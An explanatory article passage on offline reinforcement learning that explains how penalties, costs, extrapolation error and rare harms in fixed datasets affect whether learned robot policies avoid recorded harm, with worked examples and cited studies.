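# Learning from negative outcomes and penalties in offline reinforcement learning

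## Learning from a fixed record, and how penalties enter it

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use a fixed dataset of past decisions to train a program to make a series of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts. In the offline version, the program can't try actions as it learns, so it relies on a record of what some earlier decision-maker did and what followed.

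Learning from a fixed record is attractive where experiments are dangerous or costly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) discusses hospital treatment, where past records exist but nobody could let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds robots that cannot crash thousands of times and controllers that cannot overload a live network on purpose. Records from such fields often contain some harm, but programs trained on them often do not learn to avoid it.

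### A robot's log

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms without a map. They collected a log of 200,000 steps in a simulator, with 90% from runs that reached the goal and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

At each step the robot is in some *state*, which consists of the distances its laser scanner measures, its own speed and turning rate, and the distance and direction of the goal. Five times a second it takes an *action*, a commanded speed and turning rate. It then receives a *reward*, a single number. The reward is a bonus for reaching the goal, a negative number for hitting something, and otherwise a small amount proportional to the distance gained toward the goal. The negative number for hitting something is a *penalty*, which counts the harm in the same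 total as the other rewards.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward when it runs. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ just below 1, so later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the penalty for a collision ten seconds (fifty steps) ahead counts at about 60% of its full size.

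The dataset is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Whatever produced the actions is called the *behaviour policy*. For the robot, it was another trained controller; in a hospital, it would be many physicians with different habits. The dataset's *coverage* is the set of states and actions that appear often enough to learn from. An action that hardly ever appears in a given state is an *unseen action* for that state, even if it is common in others.

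### How a penalty travels backwards

A collision is recorded in the last step of a run, but the decision that made it likely may have come much earlier. The reward for that earlier step can look good because the robot was making progress. To connect outcomes to the decisions that caused them, most methods learn a *value estimate*, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The trained function that produces these estimates, usually a neural network, is called the *critic*.

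The critic learns through the *Bellman update*, which ties each estimate to the one that comes after it:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The update moves the estimate for a recorded action towards the logged reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ all come from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the policy π under training, which causes much of the difficulty in offline learning. Q-learning, a common variant, uses the action with the highest estimate as a′.

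Suppose that a collision gives a reward of −10, all other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9. In the log, a robot drives straight at a shelf through three positions: far, middle and near. The first update sets the estimate for "near, straight on" to −10. The second sets "middle, straight on" to 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the third sets "far, straight on" to 0.9 × −9 = −8.1, even though the recorded reward for that decision was zero.

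This chain holds only if the policy would keep driving straight. If it would brake at the near position, and the critic values braking at 0, then "middle, straight on" is also worth 0 and the penalty is not passed further back. This is correct if the brakes work at that distance, because the robot can still avoid the penalty. But if no run in the log shows a robot braking there, the 0 is the network's extrapolation, and if it is too high, it stops a penalty that is in the log from reaching earlier positions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that errors of this kind enter the Bellman updates and spread to other estimates.

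The remaining step, *policy extraction*, turns estimates into behaviour. The simplest way is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. Speeds and turning rates are continuous, so it's impossible to list every option, and many methods instead train a second network to output actions that the critic rates highly. Wang and colleagues more cautiously train the policy to copy recorded actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with its *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse it is than the reference value of its state. This never requires the critic to rate an action outside the log. A bad recorded action gets a small weight, but never a negative one.

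### What the missing trial changes

Suppose the critic wrongly rates a narrow gap between two shelves as passable. A robot that learns online drives into the gap, hits a shelf and receives the penalty. The new transition joins its data, and the next updates lower the estimate, so the error largely disappears after one collision. Levine and colleagues describe this correction as something that online learning provides without any extra mechanism.

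In offline learning, nobody drives into the gap until training is over, so the estimate goes uncorrected. The Bellman update uses it to compute other estimates, and the errors can accumulate from one round to the next. Policy extraction makes the problem worse because choosing the actions with the highest estimates tends to select those whose estimates are too high. According to Bista, online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot check its extrapolations.

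A second gap between training and use is that when a policy acts differently from the behaviour policy, the states it reaches also drift away from those in the log. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. Some of it is unavoidable, because a policy must depart from the record to improve on it.

### Copying the record

One way to avoid guessing about untried actions is to not estimate values at all. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state, as one would train a program to label photographs. It ignores rewards and is stable and simple. Bista recommends it as the first baseline for any offline study.

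A method that does not use rewards copies good and bad actions in roughly the proportions in which they appear in the record. If one recorded run in ten clips a particular corner, a faithful clone will clip that corner about as often. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the extreme case, in which policies cloned only from high-cost runs failed to become safe.

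The natural fix is to remove the bad runs before cloning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a public collection of logs for 38 simulated tasks in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that policies cloned from all the runs earned more reward but broke the safety limits, while policies cloned from only the safe runs mostly stayed within them. Haroon and Fleming (2026) repeated the comparison on 15 of these tasks in *Certified Safety Curation*. Policies cloned from the whole log exceeded the permitted harm on 13 tasks, compared with three for policies cloned from only the safe runs.

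The filter lowers performance much more on some tasks than on others. On a task where a four-legged simulated walker must respect a speed limit, the full clone scored 2,876 and the filtered clone 2,871, while the harm fell from 175 to 6, below the permitted 20. On one navigation task, the filter lowered the reward from about 17 to about 10.

Filtering requires someone to judge every run, and a clone of good behaviour can still fail in states that the log does not cover. Levine and colleagues show that if a clone errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can, in the worst case, grow with H²ε. If an expert could also label the states that the clone reaches, the number would grow only with Hε. For a run of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 40 mistakes rather than 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The gap arises because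 a single mistake can take the clone into a state that the log does not cover, where its training does not limit its error rate and it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. For the robot, these states are disproportionately the ones close to obstacles, because successful runs seldom go there.

### A penalty or a separate cost

A learner can use the bad runs only if the record marks the harm. The robot's log marks it with a penalty inside the reward. Bista's example of a drone-assisted communication network also includes the penalty in the reward, a single number that combines service quality, energy use and safety. This is very convenient because any reinforcement-learning method will run on such data without modification.

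A drawback of including penalties in the reward is that the agent can trade off harm against other gains. If a collision has a reward of −10, a shortcut that gains 0.2 is worth taking whenever it raises the chance of a collision by less than 2 percentage points. Perhaps that tradeoff is right, but whoever chose the penalty may not have considered it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that in deep learning generally, a penalty's weight sets a trade-off but does not specify the resulting level of harm, which has to be discovered. In one of their examples, which concerned network size rather than safety, searching for the weight that gave the required size took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, since lowering a weight relaxes a requirement but passes for routine tuning. They object to penalties for non-negotiable requirements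 but accept them for soft preferences. *CSPO* (2026) adds that in decision problems, penalties on breaches of a limit often need large or problem-specific weights, which can make a policy overly cautious. Offline learning makes weights harder to tune, because trial and error requires seeing how each trained policy behaves, which the offline setting rules out.

The alternative is to record harm as a *cost*, a separate number that is never negative, and to set a limit on it. The logs of Liu and colleagues carry such an entry next to the reward. The task then becomes a constrained decision problem:

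$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le l$$

The problem is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most l. Many papers discount both sums by γ. The limit l is in the same units as the harm, so an engineer can state, defend and check it. Offline versions commonly also require the policy to stay within some distance of the behaviour policy, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets out.

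A limit on expected cost can be met even when some runs far exceed it. Ninety-nine harmless runs and one run with a cost of 100 average out at 1, and so satisfy a limit of 1. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires an expected cost of zero. Since costs cannot be negative, harmless runs cannot offset a harmful one, but this requirement is much harder to meet.

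### Harm in the log, harm in the policy

Results so far suggest that marking the harm in the record is not enough to keep a learned policy within the permitted limit. Haroon and Fleming tested three established methods that use a cost for every transition. The methods stayed within the limit on five, four and two of the fifteen tasks respectively, far worse than simply cloning the safe runs.

The robot results are similar, on a smaller scale. When Wang and colleagues trained the robot with a standard offline method on successful runs only, it collided in 12.3% of test runs. When they added the collision runs, including the penalties, it collided in 14.8%, the highest rate among the four training schemes they compared. Results varied by about three percentage points between repeated trials, so this is weak evidence that the collision data did harm, though it is better evidence that adding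 about 20,000 steps of that data brought no visible benefit.

A trained policy may still cause a harm that is recorded and labelled in the log. This is partly because actions absent from the log can look better than penalised ones, and partly because rare harms have little effect on training.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some think a policy is safe enough if it stays close to the recorded behaviour. Others would estimate harm separately and set a limit on it. Still others would give bad outcomes more weight than they have in the average, or push the policy directly away from recorded failures.

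These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the dataset must contain harm. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses logs with no unsafe samples, supplemented by at most a hundred unsafe transitions. The second is whether failures should train the policy or only the value estimate. Wang and colleagues got their lowest collision rate, 10.9%, when they used collisions to train the critic but not the policy. The third is whether a fixed dataset can show that a policy avoids rare harm. Haroon and Fleming offer a statistical guarantee computed before any policy exists, but it covers only the share of unsafe runs in the training data, so the policy's own behaviour must still be measured.

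## Why untried actions can look better than penalised ones

A critic estimates the value of any action in any state, including actions missing from the log. For a recorded action, training repeatedly moves the estimate towards a target that includes a real reward. An unseen action gets no such update, so its estimate comes from the network's random starting weights and from training on other actions.

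Suppose a robot's log shows a collision every time the robot drove straight at a shelf, but contains no examples of it swerving left at full speed. The estimated value of driving straight becomes low. The estimate for swerving may be too high or too low, and the log has no data to correct it. A policy that picks the action with the higher estimate may therefore swerve left, even when that is worse.

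### How a wrong guess spreads

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a state that has three possible actions. The log contains only one of them, and the critic's estimate for it is close to the true value. The critic greatly overestimates one of the two unseen actions, and Q-learning uses that estimate because it builds its targets from the highest one.

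This can happen even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose a state has five actions, each truly worth −5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is −4 unless all five are too low, which happens one time in 32, so the maximum is on average about 0.94 too high. With continuous actions, a policy network that learns to output highly rated actions makes the same selection from a far larger set.

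The Bellman update then passes the error back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overestimate of 0.94 adds about 0.84 to the estimate for the preceding action. If the estimates in that earlier state are just as noisy, taking their maximum adds another 0.94, and the same happens at each step further back. The accumulated error approaches 8.4, or about 93 with a discount factor of 0.99.

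In practice, errors in value estimates are largest where the data are thinnest, so they favour actions that lead towards poorly covered states. If the errors raised every estimate equally, they would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that offline training has no new transitions to correct these errors.

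Estimates can also grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to how a network generalises. When training raises the estimate for a recorded action, it also raises the estimates for similar inputs. If these include the highest-rated action in the next state, which determines the target, the target rises too and can push the original estimate higher again.

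Suppose that raising the recorded estimate by 1 raises the next state's estimate by 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target rises by about 1.19, so the recorded estimate is now further below its target than before, and the next update is larger. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. For a single transition, the condition is:

$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$$

Here x is the recorded state and action, and x* is the next state with its highest-rated action. The function k(x*, x) measures how strongly an update at x moves the estimate at x*. For a whole dataset, the condition applies to a matrix of such terms, and training diverges if any eigenvalue of the matrix has a positive real part.

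In one experiment, Yue and colleagues used their theory and data from training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network did break down there. They also found that the highest-rated actions moved to the edge of the permitted range, which for a wheeled robot would mean full speed or the sharpest possible turn. Their analysis leaves out some stabilisers used in practice, such as computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, so it explains the mechanism of runaway growth better than its frequency.

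### The experiments that named extrapolation error

Thrun and Schwartz described the upward bias of a noisy maximum in 1993. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the offline version in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), using *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that are missing from the data. Many standard algorithms were supposed to learn from data from any behaviour policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether one of them, DDPG, which trains a critic and a policy network together, could learn from a fixed dataset.

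Their main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They prepared the data in three ways:

- **Final buffer:** One DDPG agent trained online for a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse. A new agent then learned from the complete record.
- **Concurrent:** Two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing record, but only one of them controlled the robot.
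- **Imitation:** A fully trained agent produced a million transitions of expert behaviour, and a new agent learned from those.

Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran each policy for ten episodes without noise. They also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy obtained from a sample of recorded states and actions. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three settings, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent result is perhaps the most surprising, because there was a large performance gap in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Only the data-collecting agent's value estimates stayed stable in that setting.

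When trained on expert data, the offline agent soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contains few bad actions, so it provides little evidence to keep the estimated values of those actions low. Behaviour cloning did best on the same data.

Better coverage can remove the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested DDPG on two very small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. It learned both from only 5,000 steps of random actions, because those actions covered most of what could happen.

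The same contrast appeared in video games. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained agents for nine Atari games on 10 million transitions per game, all from a single partly trained player. Standard methods generally did worse than that player, and drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier reported good results with standard methods on Atari, but they used 50 million transitions from a player's entire training history, which included many different policies. Hospital or factory records often resemble the narrower dataset, since one way of working tends to stay in place for a long time.

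*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) later complicated the explanation by repeating the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent, which learned but did not play, generally performed much worse than the active one, but it strongly overestimated values in only about 12 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues then computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's estimates, so that the passive agent's own errors no longer fed back into its training. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games. They concluded that the underlying cause is a network's extrapolation from data in which some actions are too rare, and that the Bellman update amplifies the problem. An agent can fail just by ranking a few rarely tried actions slightly too high, so a fix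 that only stops estimates from exploding is unlikely to be enough.

*SMAC* (2026) still describes value estimation errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome, mostly by keeping the policy close to the data or lowering the estimates for unseen actions.

### Why penalty-only rewards make it worse

How much harm these errors do depends partly on the initial estimates. The simplest kind of critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and an entry changes only if the log contains that pair. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, with such a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for an altered task in which every unseen action immediately ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate.

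Initial estimates are usually zero or close to it. If a log contains only penalties, every recorded value is zero or negative, so an untried action whose estimate is still zero looks at least as good as any action in the log.

Suppose a patrol robot reaches a fork with three routes. Its log contains a detour worth −1 in total discounted future reward and a shortcut worth −10, because the shortcut often leads to scrapes. Nobody has tried the third route, so its estimate stays at its initial value of 0 and the robot takes it, even though its true value could be −50. Recording more scrapes on the shortcut would not help, because the shortcut already has the lowest estimate.

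The estimate of 0 also keeps the penalties beyond the fork from lowering the value estimates for earlier decisions, as with the untested braking in front of the shelf.

Now add 1 to every reward in the log. The recorded values each rise by 10, while the estimate for the untried route remains where it was:

| Action at the fork | In the log? | Estimate with the original rewards | Estimate after adding 1 to every reward |
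|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Yes | −1 | 9 |
| Shortcut | Yes | −10 | 0 |
| Untried route | No | 0 | 0 |

The robot now takes the detour, although the log contains no new information about any of the routes. The increase of 10 comes from collecting the extra reward at every future step. For any constant b, the total is:

$$b+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding b to every reward is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting all estimates lower by b/(1−γ). In the example, the untried route in effect starts at −10 instead of 0. The recorded actions keep their order because all their values rise by the same amount. A negative shift makes untried actions more attractive, which can help online exploration.

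A shift of 0.05 would be too small, because it would raise the detour only to −0.5, still below the untried route. A shift of 2 would raise the detour to 19 and the shortcut to 10, so where the log contains only the shortcut, the robot would take it rather than try anything else. Pessimism about unseen actions can thus make a policy repeat a known harm when a safe alternative exists but is missing from the log.

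A neural network does not follow this arithmetic exactly. Gulcehre and colleagues note that unseen actions keep a default value of 0 in a table, whereas a network extrapolates from the observed data. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates stay near zero for actions very unlike the recorded ones, and that estimates for less dissimilar actions fall between zero and the values of recorded actions. This assumption may not hold, because a network can fit much of a constant shift by raising a single number in its last layer, which also raises the estimates for unseen actions.

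Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking and hopping tasks, with only 10,000 transitions per dataset. They added a constant to the rewards used by BCQ and CQL, two offline methods that already discourage unseen actions. Positive constants improved learning, while negative ones made it worse. A constant of 8 worked well on most tasks, but 1 was better on one hopping dataset and 50 was better on one walking dataset.

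These tests measured task performance rather than harm, so they do not show that reward shifting prevents accidents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge having no theory for choosing the constant, so it is as hard to tune offline as a penalty weight.

### When a collision ends the episode

The patrol robot never stops, so every route collects the extra reward forever. Many tasks end when the robot reaches its goal or hits something, and in those tasks a constant shift changes which policy is best. The shift adds b(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) to the return of a run of T steps. With b = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 1 for a run of one step and about 6.5 for a run of ten.

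Adding a constant to every reward can sometimes make a policy safer. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is ten steps away, and a collision gives −5 and ends the run immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving to the goal is worth about −6.5, so the best policy is to crash. After adding 1 to every reward, driving to the goal is worth 0 and crashing is worth −4.

The same shift can also make the best policy fail at a sensible task. Suppose a robot next to its goal can either earn 5 by arriving, which ends the run, or circle forever and earn nothing. If we add 1 to every reward, arriving is worth 6 and circling is worth 10, so circling forever becomes the best policy.

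This happens because the value after an episode ends is set to zero by convention. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes that this overrates endings when all rewards are negative and underrates them when all are positive. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which deals with rewards learned from human preferences, likewise finds that adding a constant to the rewards can change whether ending an episode is desirable. It solves this by treating a finished episode as continuing forever with zero reward.

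If the shift also applies to those further steps, the value after an episode ends becomes b/(1−γ), and the shift no longer changes the best policy. Any fault in the original rewards therefore returns, and in the ten-step example crashing would again be the better choice.

### The mirror image for a cost critic

Recording harm as a separate cost avoids mixing penalties with other rewards, but it does not avoid extrapolation error. A cost critic predicts total future cost, and a policy that has to reduce its cost looks for actions with low predictions. It therefore tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. If five actions each have a true cost of 5 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1, the lowest estimate is 4 in 31 cases out of 32. More generally, if the errors ε average zero:

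$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q_C(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{a} Q_C(s,a)$$

A cost critic estimates Q_C, the true future cost of an action. Costs are never negative, so an unseen action whose estimate stays near zero looks as safe as possible. Every cost critic therefore has the same problem as a reward critic whose log contains only penalties. Adding a positive constant to every cost would make the problem worse, because it would raise the recorded costs and leave the estimates for unseen actions low.

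In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this underestimation in two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and the predictions were consistently too low across the environments tested. An action that exceeds the cost limit can then appear to satisfy it, and its high reward makes the action attractive.

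Gao and colleagues found that underestimation persisted in online learning despite the feedback available there. The problem seems likely to be at least as bad offline, but they did not measure this.

They also tried adding a constant to the cost estimates, but this did not reliably solve the problem, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. One likely reason is that a constant makes safe and dangerous states look worse by the same amount. Their own method adds cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, and produced fewer violations.

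Pessimism therefore has to lower estimates of reward and raise estimates of cost. This is easy to get wrong when adapting existing code, because many reward methods train two critics and use the lower estimate, which is optimistic when applied to cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost estimates instead. If four critics predict costs of 2, 3, 4 and 9 and the limit is 5, the highest estimate rules out the action, while the lowest estimate and the average of 4.5 would both allow it.

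This works only if at least one critic gives a high enough estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues tried a related idea for rewards on their expert Hopper data. They used groups of four and ten critics and trained the policy to choose actions for which the critics gave similar estimates. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed poorly. Critics that learn from the same log can make the same error, so the highest of four cost estimates may still be too low.

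## Why rare harm leaves too little trace in the data

A critic can fail to learn about a rare harm even if it never has to estimate the value of an unseen action. By chance, the log may contain no examples of the harm, or so few that they barely affect training. The policy may also reach states where the log contains little useful data, or where the recorded data ends just before the harm occurs.

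### A clean record by chance

Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 each time, but with a probability of 0.001 it also causes damage that carries a penalty of 1,000. Its true average reward is 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. A safe alternative always gives 1.5, so it is the better choice.

Now suppose the log contains 500 uses of the risky action. The probability that none of them caused damage is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In that case, every recorded reward for the action is 2, and a critic that fits the data perfectly assigns the risky action the higher value. If one use caused damage, the recorded average drops to 0, and if two did, it drops to −2. The average of the estimates over many such logs would approach the true value of 1, but no single log of this size can produce that estimate.

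Ten times as much data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A log with 5,000 uses almost always contains some damage, but about one such log in eight contains at most two cases, so the risky action still looks better than the safe one.

Choosing among several actions makes a mistake more likely. If three such risky actions are available in a state, each with 500 recorded uses, the chance that at least one has no recorded harm is about 94%, and policy extraction will pick it. Pessimism about unseen actions does not help, because 500 uses would normally count as good coverage. Giving extra weight to the worst recorded outcomes does not help either, because that action's recorded outcomes are all the same.

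Recording harm as a separate cost does not solve the problem, because the log then contains 500 costs of zero. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) pointed out that the constrained methods of its time addressed frequent costs and were not designed for violations caused by rare events.

Real harms can be much rarer than one in a thousand. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) write that cars driving as safely as people do would average about 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Few logs contain even 500 uses of the same action in the same state, and revealing a harm as rare as a fatal crash would take far more.

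### A few transitions among many

Even when the log contains harmful transitions, training may give them little weight. Most methods update the network on small random batches, with every transition equally likely to appear. If one transition in 1,000 is harmful, a batch of 256 contains no harmful transitions about 77% of the time.

A long training run uses each harmful transition as often as any other, but updating the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. Suppose 1,000 recorded positions in a corridor look nearly alike. The true value is 0 at 999 of them and −10 at the last, which is next to a protruding pipe. A critic that cannot distinguish them minimises its squared error by giving them all −0.01. Even a critic that predicts 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.1, so its fit looks good. A large enough network can learn the exception,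 but updates for the neighbouring positions keep pulling its estimate for the position by the pipe back towards 0.

Liu and Feng analyse the same problem as noise in the *gradient*, the direction in which an update changes the network. They assume that only a fraction ρ of the samples carries information about safety. The others cancel out on average but still add noise. If gradients are about as large for ordinary samples as for critical ones, then:

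$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

The left side is the variance when every sample contributes, and σ²_critical is the variance when only the critical ones do. With ρ = 0.001, training on all samples needs at least 1,000 times as many samples for an equally precise gradient. The assumption about gradient sizes is most plausible early in training, when the network is close to its random starting point.

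Experiments with online agents show that a large penalty does not make up for the rarity of harm in the data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. As a policy improved, catastrophic states became a tiny share of its training data, and the network forgot them. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that in an agent that had mastered the video game Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and three in ten. An offline log does not change during training, so its share of harmful examples cannot shrink, but that share may be just as small from the start.

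Lipton and colleagues addressed this by training a second network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples come from states that preceded a catastrophe, however rare those states are. The method subtracts the predicted danger from the target in the Bellman update. On small test problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely.

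### What studies of unbalanced logs show

Two studies from 2023 tested offline methods on deliberately unbalanced logs. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built logs in which a few states appear very often and most appear rarely. Their simplest task was a grid of four connected rooms with a goal in the last one. The controller that produced the log moved correctly only 10% of the time at first, rising to 100%, so the log contained many poor moves in the first room and a few near-perfect ones in the last.

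A policy trained on this log using CQL with low pessimism escaped from the first room but failed in the last, where the value estimates were poor. A policy trained with high pessimism succeeded in the last room but copied the bad moves in the first.

On a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20 as the imbalance grew. Jiang and colleagues compared 500 state-action pairs near the start with 500 near the goal. Errors were larger near the goal, where data were scarce. Sampling high-error transitions more often, which can help in online reinforcement learning, made the policy worse. They attribute this to distribution shift, because resampling changes the behaviour policy that the data appear to come from.

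In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) mixed runs from a random policy with runs from a better one, with the better runs making up 1% to 50% of the log. Across 72 datasets for simulated walking and hopping robots, standard offline methods did little better than the average recorded run when poor runs dominated. These methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, most of which were bad.

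One method learns a weight for each transition so that the weighted log resembles data from a higher-scoring behaviour policy. It outperformed uniform sampling, especially when the runs began from varied starting points.

The rare data in these logs are mostly good behaviour, and neither study measured harm. The finding that estimates are worse in rarely recorded states should also apply to rare harm, because it does not depend on whether the rare data are good or bad. The finding that staying close to the majority behaviour gives worse results applies less well. If most recorded behaviour is harmless, copying it may be fairly safe, unless the harmless cases are ones where a risky action happened to go well.

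Weights chosen to favour high reward could make the problem worse, because they tend to move training away from penalised transitions. Hong and colleagues got better results by applying the weights to value learning as well as to the policy, but when harm is rare, this could leave the critic with even less evidence of it. They also warn that a run can score well because it started close to the goal. A run that took a serious risk without causing harm would mislead a learner in the same way.

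### How small errors lead to unrecorded states

A harm that is rare in the log can become common once the policy is deployed, because distribution shift can take the policy to the states where that harm happens. For instance, if a robot trained by behavior cloning steers slightly too close to a wall, it is likely to make a larger steering error next.

The worst-case H²ε bound that Levine and colleagues give for a clone follows from a short sum. If the first mistake comes at step t, all H − t + 1 steps from there on may be wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is roughly:

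$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

Doubling the run's length quadruples this number, because there are twice as many chances to make a first mistake and, on average, twice as many steps left after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the expert during training.

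Some common assumptions make the result less severe. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which is large when the policy gives a recorded action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the clone uses one network for all time steps, the shortfall in reward for a given number of recorded runs grows at most linearly with H. If the total reward also has a fixed maximum, the bound does not grow with H. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap to the expert.

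These guarantees hold only if the network can represent the expert's policy, and growth can become quadratic again if the expert acts partly at random. Consulting the expert helps most when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure recoverability by the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If one action can ruin the whole run, for example by causing irreversible harm, the bound for learning with the expert's help also becomes quadratic.

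The worst case is more severe with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, in both cloning and offline reinforcement learning from expert data. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grows by 5% a step reaches about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

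This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot tell apart from the expert data. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, so a learner that closely imitates the recorded behaviour will amplify errors in one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing worked better in the long run than every learned policy.

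The result applies to policies whose actions vary smoothly with the state, with at most some fixed random noise added. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time, and proved that cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path. Foster and colleagues' steady results on the walker, which also has continuous actions, suggest that exponential growth is possible but not typical.

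Adding data from the states where a policy fails can improve its performance there but worsen it elsewhere. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected failures of a robot-control model in simulated household tasks and had a person take over and finish each task. They then trained the model to copy 2,320 of these recoveries. Its success rate from new failure states was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a version trained for just as long on the original demonstrations.

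However, its success rate from normal starting positions was 30 points lower than the original model's. Mixing the original demonstrations back in reduced the gap to 16.5 points, but the mixture helped very little under a stricter time limit.

### Records that stop before the harm

A drifting policy most needs data from the states just before an accident, but people who collect data have good reason to end a run there. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* describes robot logs in which someone stops the robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is still safe, although the robot's momentum would soon have carried it into the obstacle.

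An *infeasible state* breaks no safety limit yet, but no policy can avoid a violation from there. Infeasibility therefore does not depend on the policy in use, according to *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). Formal definitions, such as the one in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), also include states already in violation.

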